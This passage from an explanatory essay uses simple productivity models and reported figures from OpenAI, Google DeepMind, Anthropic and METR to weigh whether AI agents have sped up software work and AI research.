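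output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1 and the amount of code rises to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. The full model has several stages but leads to the same conclusion, that the stages done by humans soon limit output.

Unreliable agents add the cost of checking. If a person needs an hour for a task and 15 minutes to check an agent's attempt, and has to redo every failure, the expected times are

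50% success: 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes

80% success: 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes

If checking takes 35 minutes, the expected time at a 50% success rate is 65 minutes, so the person would finish sooner without the agent. This may help explain why experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools in an earlier field study that He and colleagues cite.

Companies also have to fit AI into their existing work. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, gains were concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in the oldest ones. They compare this with investment in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only when businesses also reorganised work and trained staff. Many jobs also include tasks that no current benchmark covers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls the model almost as good as human experts at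 most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

These obstacles are a reason to expect small effects at first, but they can also make later effects sudden. In the example, AI makes 40% of the work five times faster, which makes the whole job about 1.5 times faster. If AI sped up 90% of the work that much, the whole job would be 3.6 times faster, and if it sped up all of it, five times. Speeding up the last few human tasks adds the most, so a forecaster should pay more attention to which tasks AI still can't do than to its average score.

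### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI research is the paid work that matters most for transformative AI, because faster research could produce better AI, which could then speed up research again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. The median researcher OpenAI surveyed said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

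That answer shows that researchers value the agents highly, but it doesn't show that research is moving 30% faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction, and that models are still weak at planning experiments.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors)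 a major factor in recent gains.

Both claims can be true. For example, the index might have risen by ten points a year when people did all the research. If ideas have since become harder to find, people alone might now add six points a year, while AI's help adds four. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress was no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu was also discussing faster releases, and a company can release models more often without improving them more each year.

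The accounts conflict over what caused the gains. In October DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu was counting Argon among the recent gains, he gave AI a much larger role than the company had a few weeks earlier. The October account is better evidence because it includes measurements, though only the company can check them.

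The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic, where METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if they were right, working 12 times faster on half of the work would make the whole only about 1.8 times as fast.

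Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

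METR's estimate also depends on benchmarks, because the 1.9 is the rate at which an index of test scores rose. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. If AI has mainly made it faster to train models that do well on such tasks, the index could keep accelerating without progress toward transformative AI accelerating as much. But if those tasks include the ones that now hold back AI research, the index could understate the coming progress toward transformative AI.
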